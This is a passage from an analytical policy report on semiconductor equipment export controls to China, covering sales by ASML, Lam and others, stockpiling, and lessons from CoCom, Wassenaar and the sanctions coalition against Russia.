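American companies sold much less than ASML and Tokyo Electron to customers that were already on a list. The two foreign companies usually didn't need American permission for those sales. But the last row shows that, relative to their size, Lam and KLA sold about as much as their foreign competitors to companies that Washington had restricted by early 2025. Lam and KLA made most of those sales before the restrictions began.

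According to one footnote in the study, American sales to companies already restricted at the time grew by 16% and the other measure fell. This contradicts the main text and the dollar figures, probably because the two definitions are swapped in the footnote.

Lam's figures show how quickly business can move to new customers. Companies that were already restricted provided 29% of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7% in 2024. Over the same period, the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%. The difference between these shares suggests that Lam's sales to companies that were not yet restricted, but would be by February 2025, rose from about $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion.

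The Select Committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales from old customers to substitutes for them. This is possible, but the new factories were buying their first machines at the time and might have ordered them from Lam anyway. Either way, BIS listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn too late to stop them from buying a great deal. The committee's leaders had named all three in a letter to the Commerce Department in October 2024, two months before the listing.

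BIS also allowed many sales to companies it had listed. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22. The rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision. A second toolmaker made 66 applications over nearly the same period, of which BIS approved 39 and refused 5. Where BIS reached a decision, it approved more than 80% of these applications. The committee thinks the licences very probably covered machines for older chips, although its data didn't identify the items.

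### Backfill

Backfill by Dutch and Japanese companies explains only part of the rise in China's purchases.

China spent about $15 billion more with the five toolmakers in 2024 than in 2022. American sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $1 billion, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to those companies rose by between $2.8 billion and $4.2 billion, or at most 28% of the total increase.

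Much of that 28% wasn't backfill either. ASML made $2.98 billion of the 2024 sales, and its main product is lithography machines, for which it has no serious American competitor. Those sales undermined the purpose of the American listings but didn't replace American machines. Tokyo Electron, however, competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam. It sold $1.23 billion of equipment to restricted companies in 2024, enough in principle to cover the whole American loss. It is unclear how much of this was new business, because the committee combines Tokyo Electron's growth since 2022 with ASML's.

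Total American sales to China did not collapse, as they would have if backfill were the main explanation. Lam's percentages imply that its Chinese revenue grew from about $4.4 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2024. But the American companies as a group grew more slowly in China than ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose combined Chinese revenue roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024.

These calculations miss backfill to unlisted buyers. For example, Japan's controls began nine months after the American ones, and in the meantime a Japanese company could legally sell some types of machine to any factory in China when an American competitor could not. Researchers would need sales by type of machine to measure this backfill, and the study gives those only for lithography.

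### Stockpiling

The lithography figures are the best evidence that Chinese companies bought early because they expected tighter rules. They show the share of ASML's machines, by number, that went to China:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV (finer patterns) | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography (coarser patterns) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

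After the Dutch licensing rule of 2023, Chinese orders for two of ASML's best immersion machines, the 2050i and 2100i, fell to zero in 2024, and orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled. Buyers may have been hurrying to get the 1980i before the Dutch extended licensing to it that September, or they may have needed a replacement for the better machines they could no longer buy, and either motive would produce the same jump in orders.

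China's share of immersion lithography machines rose by 44 percentage points. Its share of dry machines rose by 28 points, even though buyers had less reason to fear new controls on them. Fear of new controls may explain some of the difference, but something besides stockpiling was clearly increasing China's share of both.

Some of the toolmakers gave the Select Committee a simpler explanation. Customers outside China cut their investment in 2023, which freed capacity to ship orders from China that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. Chinese companies had placed many of those orders before the October 2022 controls, so they weren't reacting to that rule. They could still have been preparing for restrictions, since Washington had already listed Huawei and SMIC.

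The committee's totals are consistent with this account. They imply that the five companies' sales outside China fell from about $69 billion in 2022 to $60 billion in 2024, which contributed to the rise in China's share of revenue from 25% to 39%. If sales elsewhere had held steady, the share would still have risen to about 36%, so most of the increase came from China buying more.

If Chinese buyers were stockpiling, their orders should eventually fall. In October 2025 ASML (2025) told investors to expect Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026 from a very strong level in 2024 and 2025. But orders can also fall because factories have finished expanding. According to Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling, though he had an interest in reassuring shareholders.

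Quarterly figures are too erratic to show how the controls affected China's purchases. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, according to *ASML Q3 2025 slides*. No major new rule explains a change of that size, and a few deliveries of expensive machines, to China or elsewhere, can change the share substantially.

### Company results in 2026

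By 2026, toolmakers had more orders than they could easily fill. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026) reports that ASML's third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion. That was about 25% more than in the previous quarter, and ASML expected €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, according to *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) on the Chinese finance site 金融界. A year earlier, ASML had promised only that 2026 sales would not fall below those of 2025. Applied Materials' revenue rose 53% to $10.41 billion in the quarter to October (Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026)).

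These worldwide totals can't confirm that sales to China fell as ASML had forecast, but they suggest that a toolmaker can grow quickly without relying on growth in China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2022 that if China were excluded, customers would build the factories elsewhere and the company's 2030 outlook would change little.

The boom also makes it harder to judge the controls from 2026 sales. In 2023 weak demand elsewhere freed machines for China. In 2026 Chinese buyers had to compete with factories serving the AI industry, so China's share could fall even if governments refused no additional licences. ASML planned to increase its capacity for immersion DUV machines by 30% in 2027, from around 130 in 2026. If demand from other countries weakens before then, more of these machines could become available to China, unless new rules prevent it.

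### Growth in older chips

Chinese companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to buy equipment. Cars, appliances and industrial machines mostly use older chips, and BIS designed its countrywide controls to avoid restricting production of those chips. The Select Committee found that China's share of the market for older chips was growing, while its capacity to make advanced logic chips, which do the computing in AI processors, had grown little since 2020. The large purchases of dry lithography machines fit this explanation well.

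"Ordinary" growth in China still involves a lot of government money. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. The main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, including $48 billion in the latest. A company with this support may build a factory that a private investor would consider unprofitable, and may do so partly because the government fears future controls. Growth and stockpiling are therefore hard to separate even in principle.

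The model of machine a factory buys doesn't show which chips it will make. The 1980i, for example, is useful for 28-nanometre chips, but SMIC can also use it for 7-nanometre ones. If a company says it is buying the machine for older chips, the sale counts as ordinary growth in the data, even if the company later uses the machine for advanced chips.

China may have made some of the extra purchases because the controls worked. Multi-patterning with DUV takes more machines per chip than EUV does, so a control that makes production less efficient can raise China's spending on equipment.

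### The missing EUV machines

ASML sold no EUV machines to China from 2022 to 2024, the only years for which the committee had full-year data. This is the controls' clearest success in the sales record. China bought 59% of the lithography machines ASML sold in 2024 but accounted for only 36% of the company's revenue, largely because the most expensive machines all went elsewhere.

The EUV restriction has advantages that most other controls lack. It covers the only supplier and every buyer in China, so setting up a new front company doesn't get around it. An EUV machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs its maker's engineers, so it is unattractive to smuggle. ASML has said it would effectively have to shut down without Carl Zeiss's optics, so a Chinese competitor would need to reproduce Zeiss's work as well.

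The committee says that ASML's best DUV immersion machines can be used to make 5-nanometre chips and sometimes 3-nanometre ones. ASML replied that this would also require advanced etching and deposition equipment, and that the share of usable chips would probably be too low to be economical. A government that badly wants a few chips for its army may accept such losses, but they are a serious obstacle to supplying a whole AI industry.

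China's 2015 industrial plan called for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. When the committee published its study, no Chinese company had a commercially viable machine of either type, although SMIC was reportedly testing a DUV prototype. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress (Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026)). Fouquet knows the technology well, but he was also reassuring investors about competition.

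### Chinese AI chips and Chinese-made tools

Estimates of how many AI chips China makes differ widely. The Select Committee collected several for Huawei's Ascend processors in 2025. American officials put production at no more than 200,000. A press report suggested the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most powerful model at the time. SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000 because it thought Huawei could draw on a stockpile of foreign-made components. It forecast a drop to about 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory remained scarce.

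The higher estimate is therefore poor evidence that Chinese factories had overcome the equipment controls. Some of those processors would depend on parts that a foreign manufacturer may have supplied in violation of the rules, which would be a failure of the chip controls rather than the equipment controls. The 2026 forecast may be a better guide to what China can produce with its own memory, but it dates from September 2025 and does not measure what Huawei has made since.

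American companies were expected to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Even 800,000 Ascends would be less than 6% of that. The gap in computing power is probably wider, since many of the American chips were Nvidia Blackwells with two to four times the performance of a 910C. The Ascend figure covers only China's manufacturing, and Chinese companies can also use imported chips.

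Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly from a small base. They supplied 14% of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Most of this progress was outside lithography. Their share has probably risen since 2023, given their funding. In 2025, SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker that works closely with Huawei, sought to raise $2.8 billion for a subsidiary.

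ITIF's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) summarises an opinion piece in which Daniel Castro repeats the criticism that the controls accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency. The Select Committee's response to this kind of argument is that Beijing was already spending as much as its toolmakers could absorb. It believes that much broader controls would slow the toolmakers down, because they would have to replace every type of foreign machine at once and would have fewer working factories in which to test their own. The growth between 2020 and 2023 doesn't show which view is right, because it began before the 2022 controls and continued after them.

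### What happened to American suppliers

How much a control withheld depends on what China would have bought without it. China bought $38 billion worth of equipment in 2024. If it would have bought $50 billion worth without the controls, they withheld $12 billion worth. If it would have spent the same $38 billion, the controls changed what it bought but not how much it spent. Economists try to estimate the difference by comparing companies that a control affected with similar companies that it did not.

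Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected every addition of a Chinese organisation to the Entity List and two related BIS lists, then used a commercial database to find which American companies had been selling to those organisations. Their study, *Securing Technological Leadership*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, over the three years before and after a listing.

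Affected suppliers lost 8.6% of their revenue and cut their workforce by 6.6% relative to the comparison group. They did not significantly reduce investment. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass goods on or face controls next. Over the following three years, they did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

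The study's best-known figure is a loss of $130 billion in stock market value. Share prices of 156 affected suppliers fell by an average of 2.5% around the announcements, after adjusting for wider market movements. The average company lost $857 million in value, which the economists multiplied by the number of companies to get the total. That total reflects what investors expected at the time, not a sum of lost sales, and it excludes any benefit to national security.

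Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies that already supplied the listed companies had higher revenue after the listings, especially those from countries allied with the United States. This is good evidence that some backfill took place. But the economists used each supplier's total revenue, so they couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the listed customers or whether it covered the sales American suppliers had lost.

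The study's sample includes telecoms, transport and electronics companies and mostly predates the large purchases of 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to the five toolmakers. The finding that suppliers couldn't replace lost business seems to conflict with Wennink's confidence that customers would build elsewhere. But ASML has hardly any competitors and sells to an industry that is growing very fast, so a smaller supplier of ordinary components may have a much harder time replacing lost sales.

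CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* responds to Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study. It accepts that controls cost American companies sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, a lost sale does the most damage when a foreign company makes it instead, so the size of this backfill matters more than the size of the American loss. Backfill is also what the New York Fed study measures least well.

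### Did anyone replace the American goods?

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the question from the Chinese side, using a 2007 rule that required licences for certain American goods if the exporter knew they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but officials removed 18 before it took effect. The economists could therefore compare Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only goods in the removed categories.

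The first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the second group's. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other countries did not make up for the loss. If the United States had supplied less than about 62% of these imports beforehand, imports from other countries must have fallen too.

This result suggests that foreign competitors do not always replace the restricted supply. However, officials had considered whether other countries sold the same goods when deciding which ones to remove from the rule, so the goods that stayed under control were probably harder to replace than those in the comparison group. The finding therefore supports controls on products with few foreign suppliers, such as EUV machines, more than controls on widely available products.

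The same rule also encouraged Chinese innovation. Companies that had imported the controlled goods increased research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of those goods more than quadrupled their applications for related patents. Patents don't show whether the new products were good enough to replace the imports, because a company can patent an etching tool years before it can sell a reliable one. But the increases began soon after the rule and grew over time, so a study of only the first two or three years of a control may miss much of its effect on domestic substitutes.

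## Two other coalitions: CoCom and the controls on Russia

China could buy so much equipment after 2022 partly because the toolmakers' home governments had different rules. An obvious remedy is a wider coalition with common rules, and Western governments have built two such coalitions against other targets. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted technology exports to communist countries from 1949 to 1994. Since 2022, nearly forty governments have restricted sales of chips and other goods to Russia.

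### How CoCom worked

The United States, Britain and France founded CoCom through a secret gentlemen's agreement, without a treaty. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept separate lists for nuclear goods and weapons, and an industrial list for dual-use goods such as computers, semiconductors and machine tools.

Members could still sell listed goods if every other member agreed. If a West German company wanted to sell a listed computer to a Polish factory, its government could ask the committee in Paris for an exception, which any other member could block. For less powerful models, a government could approve the sale itself and inform the others. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members largely stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

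Adding an item to a list also required every member's consent. A disagreement therefore kept existing controls in place but blocked new ones, which is awkward when technology changes quickly.

According to a CIA paper, CoCom's decisions were unanimous but not binding. Each government carried them out through its own laws, licensing offices and customs service. CoCom had only 14 staff in the 1980s and could not inspect or fine anyone.

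### Why members cheated

CoCom's members faced the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and the temptation to sell grew. According to the CIA, controls loosened through 1979 because Soviet factories had learned to make some of the listed goods, members wanted the trade that détente made possible, and countries outside CoCom were selling many of the same items.

Washington tried to reverse this in the 1980s. A 1984 press report, *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, describes angry debates over about 100 American requests, most of which would have tightened the embargo. The disputed goods included robots, personal computers and diesel engines. West Europeans doubted that controlling robotics made sense because they considered it already widespread. William Root, who had resigned from the State Department partly over its export control strategy, said American negotiators opened with unrealistic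 demands that they expected to bargain down. Root thought this damaged Washington's credibility and weakened discipline among allies whose cooperation was voluntary.

Allies also suspected that American officials used the committee to hold up European deals while approving similar American ones. For example, Washington discouraged allies from making certain sales to the Soviet Union, but President Carter later reversed a decision to deny the American company Sperry-Univac a licence for a similar sale.

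Soviet intelligence exploited weak enforcement by setting up dummy companies and routing goods through neutral countries. American intelligence estimated in 1982 that about 70% of the militarily useful Western technology Moscow obtained came through its spy services. That figure excludes the technology Moscow sought but failed to get, so it is not a leakage rate.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers. A more precisely shaped propeller makes a submarine harder to hear. CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement to the Soviet bloc. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* explains that both companies obtained licences from their own governments by understating the goods' specifications.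 Other CoCom members had no chance to object, because the paperwork described goods that did not need their consent.

Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985. In another, which King's College London also reports, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other evidence. No licensing officer or customs inspector caught the companies in either account. While investigating, Norwegian police also found that a French company, Forest-Liné, had sold the Soviet Union machines for making parts of military aircraft.

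It is hard to say how much the propeller machines mattered. Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because a spy in the US Navy had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear them.

The case exposed a weakness in Japanese licensing that a common list could not fix. A study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the system as based largely on trust. Officials trusted companies to fill in their applications truthfully, and companies trusted officials to process them quickly and fairly. The arrangement had worked for over thirty years without major controversy, but perhaps only because nobody had checked it closely.

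Japan responded with longer prison sentences and more licensing staff, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In January 1988, CoCom's members agreed to tighten enforcement and shorten their list, according to the press report *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. They relaxed controls on medium-power personal computers such as the Apple IIGS but kept them on more powerful machines. Allied officials hoped the agreement would dissuade Congress from punishing Toshiba. Later that year, Congress barred the US government for three years from buying most Toshiba and Kongsberg products.

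Enforcing a shorter list more strictly makes sense when inspectors are scarce. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* recommended a similar bargain on a larger scale, with a common "wall" of controls on exports to the East and much freer trade within the West. The panel thought this arrangement would eventually have to include rapidly industrialising countries outside CoCom, because they could sell the same goods.

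CoCom did not last long enough to try this fully. International Business-Government Counsellors found that by 1990 West Europeans no longer expected a Warsaw Pact invasion, and many, especially in Germany, saw the East as a market. They welcomed an American proposal to cut the controls to a "core list" but wondered how far Washington would go. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

Soviet computing stayed well behind Western computing throughout CoCom's existence, but central planning also held it back. CoCom's overall effect remains a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how the same planned economy would have done with free access to Western technology.

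### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996, with Russia as a member from the start. Its purpose, very different from CoCom's, was to make trade in weapons and dual-use goods more transparent. No member can veto another's sale, so the Netherlands can license a listed machine for China even if every other member objects.

New listings still need every member's consent, as they did in CoCom. In 2022 and 2023, Russia used this rule to block controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and AI chips, and the members could agree only on minor and editorial changes.

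Spain, the Netherlands and the United States put the failed proposals into their national rules. From mid-2024, Britain, Canada and other members adopted matching controls, mostly with little explanation. The similarity of the controls suggests that officials were working from the same drafts. In September 2024, the United States exempted countries with equivalent controls from some of its new licence requirements, which gave other countries a reason to adopt them. The EU added many of the same items to its common list a year later.

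Governments can therefore get around Russia's veto without founding a new organisation. However, the result is looser than CoCom, because each government chooses its own starting date and can approve a sale without asking the others. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) points out that companies, regulators and other governments interpret control lists differently, so even identical wording may lead to different decisions.

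### The coalition against Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, governments that had never belonged to CoCom, including South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, joined the controls on Russia. The coalition has 38 members, counting each EU country separately, and includes the home countries of almost every important maker of advanced chips.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement | Coalition against Russia |
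|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end | 42 | 38 |
| Target | Communist countries | No named country | Russia |
| Who must agree to control an item | Every member | Every member | Each government decides for itself |
| Who can stop a member's sale | Any other member | No other member | No other member, although US rules reach many foreign goods |

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan share a list of 50 types of "common high-priority" goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The list identifies the goods by six-digit customs code, so a bank or customs officer can search for them without understanding the technology. Officials divided the goods into six tiers, from integrated circuits, which have the highest priority, to computer-controlled machine tools.

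Beyond this shared list, coordination is much weaker. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compiles the bans each country imposed, down to ten-digit product codes. The British and EU lists were very similar, but the EU's overlapped little with those of Australia, Canada or Taiwan. Products banned by at least one country made up more than 80% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. But the bans covered only 36% of those imports, because Russia had bought the rest from countries that did not restrict that product or did not join the coalition at all.

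### How far imports fell

Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs records to compare goods from countries that had banned them with goods from countries that had not. Between the invasion and the end of 2023, imports of the banned goods fell by an average of 62% relative to the others. The decline grew to nearly 80% by December 2023. In their December 2025 paper, they lowered the average to 55%. Imports of the same products from friendly countries rose by almost 150%. Imports of sanctioned products from all sources combined fell by 27%, so other routes made up for about half of the loss.

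The records also list where goods were made. Almost all of Russia's extra imports from friendly countries were made elsewhere, particularly in countries that had banned their sale to Russia. Leakage to Russia was therefore mostly diversion, with much less backfill by Chinese or Turkish manufacturers.

Russian companies that had imported the banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue relative to other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. They also won less government business, so extra state orders did not offset the lost revenue. Military suppliers fared about as badly as the rest.

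But Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of the components that Ukrainian military intelligence considers critical to Russian weapons. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) similarly found, in *Working Around Sanctions*, that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost supply of a third of sanctioned products but two thirds of strategic ones. Russia seems to have concentrated its smuggling on what its army needed most.

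The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, gives a more favourable picture. Its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Russia's imports of goods on the common list had fallen by more than half for an extended period and had not returned to pre-war levels.

The disagreement comes largely from gaps in the data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the unofficial customs records that researchers use are incomplete after 2023. The tracker therefore relies on the exports that other countries report. The April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) warns that this method misses some of the trade, particularly from China and Hong Kong. The United Arab Emirates publishes no detailed figures at all.

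An earlier KSE study used Russian customs records. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes its figures for "battlefield goods":

| Period | Average monthly imports | Change from before the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sanctions | $1,040 million | – |
| First six months of sanctions | $565 million | Down about 45% |
| January to October 2023 | $932 million | Down about 10% |

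Russia's supply fell sharply at first, but most of it had recovered within about a year. A 10% fall could still leave shortages, because Russia's arms factories needed many more components during the war than before it. No equally complete source covers 2024 and 2025, and the true fall was probably smaller than exporters' figures suggest.

### How the trade moved

China's share of Russia's reported imports of common-list goods rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Direct sales from coalition countries almost disappeared. The pattern varied by product:

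- **Power converters:** Chinese suppliers replaced nearly everything the coalition had sold. By 2025 they accounted for 95% of reported exports to Russia.
- **Processors and other integrated circuits:** Hong Kong took over from the coalition. It mostly re-exports chips made elsewhere, so many of these were probably coalition products.
- **Bearings and optical parts:** Russia turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its supply probably fell little.
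- **Computer-controlled machine tools:** This was the only tier in which Russia's imports rose. Before the war nearly all of them came from coalition countries, and now Russia depends on Chinese ones.

Risinger and colleagues also found signs of stockpiling. Russian imports of the highest-priority chips from the Netherlands jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, two months before the invasion.

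Pressure on third countries sometimes worked quickly. Russia's imports of electronic components and similar goods from India rose from at most $10 million in a typical month of 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about such business. Since December 2023, Washington had been able to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and a bank with customers around the world has far more to lose from such penalties than a small electronics trader.

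*A game of cat and mouse*, from the Warsaw research centre OSW, found that countries that had not joined the sanctions typically stopped suspicious trade only when the sanctioning states pressured them.

Recent reporting by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, suggests that Russian buyers have moved from branded Western components to custom circuit boards from little-known manufacturers, many of them in China and Hong Kong. These boards may still contain Western chips, but customs records will show only the boards.

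Russian officials also report a fall in "parallel imports", Western-brand goods that traders bring in without the trademark owner's consent. These were worth $20.9 billion from January to November 2025, 45% less than a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). The total includes consumer goods such as iPhones, so it is weak evidence about weapons. Russians may also have switched to Chinese brands.

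### What Russia paid

A control can hurt the target by raising prices even if the goods get through. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that the prices of sanctioned goods sold to Russia rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other customers, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025).

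Higher prices make trade look healthier than it is. Fortune (2025) reports that the value of Russia's purchases of ball bearings from China rose by 76% even though the quantity fell by 13%, because the price of each bearing had doubled.

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Yet for most of the war, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50%. Both figures can be true because they compare Russia's price with different baselines. If a Chinese company sells a part for $10 to most customers and $40 to Russia, while the world price is $30, Russia pays 300% more than the company's other customers but 33% more than the world price.

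These premiums are rough estimates. The customs codes group cheap and expensive versions of a product together, and Russia may now buy better Chinese goods than other customers do. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, before most of the controls. The premium over world prices also appears to have fallen in recent months, and Risinger and Hilgenstock don't yet know why.

The extra cost burdens Russian industry as a whole but does little to stop a particular weapon from being built. If a missile costs $1 million and contains 50 chips that normally cost $10 each, paying four times as much for the chips adds $1,500, or 0.15% of the missile's price. Poor quality may matter more. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites surveys in which Russian companies said that substitutes, particularly Chinese ones, were often worse than the originals.

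### American chips in Russian weapons

In September 2024, three months before its report on BIS, the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published findings on four American chipmakers: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. Investigators had repeatedly found their products in Russian weapons, including the Kh-101 cruise missile. A Ukrainian agency had counted 2,797 foreign components in such weapons, 72% of them American. Many of the chips were made after the invasion, so Russia was still obtaining new ones.

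The four companies exported more than 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, and 2.4 times as many to Turkey. These increases are suspicious, but exports to Kazakhstan had started from almost nothing. Most of the chips that reached Russia are thought to have passed through China and Hong Kong, where the companies' sales were much larger and had fallen. A few million diverted chips would be too few to notice in those totals.

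The chipmakers sell much of their output through distributors, which resell it to many smaller customers. Texas Instruments and Intel did not routinely audit their distributors' export controls. In July 2023, an informant sent Texas Instruments photographs of boxes supposedly bound for Russia and named a customer of its largest distributor. Both companies stopped selling to that customer, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor. People could also buy chips directly from the Texas Instruments website by ticking a box to confirm that the chips were not for military use.

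Researchers from Conflict Armament Research, which examines captured weapons, asked the manufacturers to trace individual chips. The responses varied widely:

| Company | Response to trace requests |
|---|---|
| AMD | Answered within three to four months, with shipping dates and distributors where available |
| Intel | Answered 31 requests, more than two thirds of them after six months or longer |
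| Analog Devices | Had not engaged with 20 requests by March 2024 |
| Texas Instruments | Had not answered any of more than 100 requests by July 2024 |

The delays matter because a trace can identify the trader who diverted the chips, and that trader may still be in business. Faster checks were possible. When BIS gave the four companies customs data in early 2024, all of them found risky buyers in their own sales records. AMD then ran a special search with commercial software and found 11 more. Analog Devices, which had set up a team to look for unauthorised resale, blocked $66 million of sales in its 2023 financial year.

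The staff chose these companies because their chips kept turning up in weapons, so their sales may be more exposed than those of other chipmakers. The findings also do not show how many chips better audits would have stopped. A distributor's customer can pass an audit and still sell to someone who has not passed one. Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in more than 800,000 transactions in the first ten months of 2023.

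### Why China is a different target

The leakage of chips to Russia is a poor guide to how well a coalition could control chipmaking equipment. Russia mostly needs cheap, common chips, which a trader can carry by the thousand in a suitcase and which work without the manufacturer's help. A lithography machine fills a room, has a known buyer and depends on its maker's engineers. The leakage is a better guide to the smuggling of AI chips, although a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars is easier to track than a ten-dollar component.

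Russia could also buy from China. The increase in Russia's machine tool imports shows that export controls can fail for complex equipment too if a large producer stays outside the coalition. China has no comparable outside supplier of advanced lithography machines, although it has far more money and engineers than Russia to develop its own.

Joining the earlier coalitions cost most members relatively little. Western countries did only a small share of their trade with the Soviet bloc, and Risinger and colleagues found that even before the war, Russia bought an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of high-priority goods. But China provided 39% of the five main toolmakers' revenue in 2024. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* argues that China's deep integration into the world economy makes a new CoCom necessary. That integration also makes a new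 CoCom much more expensive for its members.

The Russian case offers some evidence that this cost matters. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden had sent an unusually large share of their high-priority exports to Russia. Risinger and colleagues found that countries with such large shares were generally the slowest to cut ties and the most likely to increase sales to Russia's customs partners, although the sums were often too small to prove evasion. Most of these countries feared Russia more than other members did, yet their companies found it hard to leave the market. South Korean and Dutch companies have much more to lose in China, and their governments do not see China as a comparable military threat.

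## The negotiating record: agreement, pressure and the MATCH Act

Allied governments have restricted sales to China several times, even though their companies had much to lose. Washington has used intelligence briefings, private talks, claims of jurisdiction and joint declarations to secure these restrictions. The MATCH Act, still a bill on 9 December 2026, would add a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

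### The EUV licence that lapsed

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 how the US government stopped the sale. American officials first looked for a way to block it themselves, but a Commerce Department audit found that American content made up less than 25% of the machine's value, so US rules didn't apply. They then held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and in July the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. Soon afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, and the $150 million machine never shipped.

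This episode created no binding commitments. The Netherlands signed no agreement, and it needed no new law because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list. It could have approved the next application, but it has kept refusing for more than seven years.

The refusal was relatively easy to sustain because ASML had no competitor who could take the order and could sell its EUV machines to other customers. The case therefore shows that patient persuasion can work when an ally gives up one sale that no one else can make. It is weaker evidence about older machines, which ASML already sells to China in large numbers. The Reuters account also does not show whether the intelligence or the personal attention from Washington changed Dutch minds.

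### The understanding of January 2023

After BIS acted alone on 7 October 2022, American officials spent almost four months trying to bring in the Dutch and the Japanese. The three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They have never published a text, so outsiders have to infer its terms from what each government did next:

| | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
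| Announced its plans | 31 March 2023 | 8 March 2023 |
| Put its rules into force | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Time from the understanding to the rules | 177 days | 217 days |
| Time from the American rules to its own | 289 days | 329 days |

Both governments evidently accepted a political commitment to control certain machines, but neither agreed to a common licensing policy, a shared list of buyers or a duty to consult the others before approving a sale. Each could later weaken its rules without breaking a treaty.

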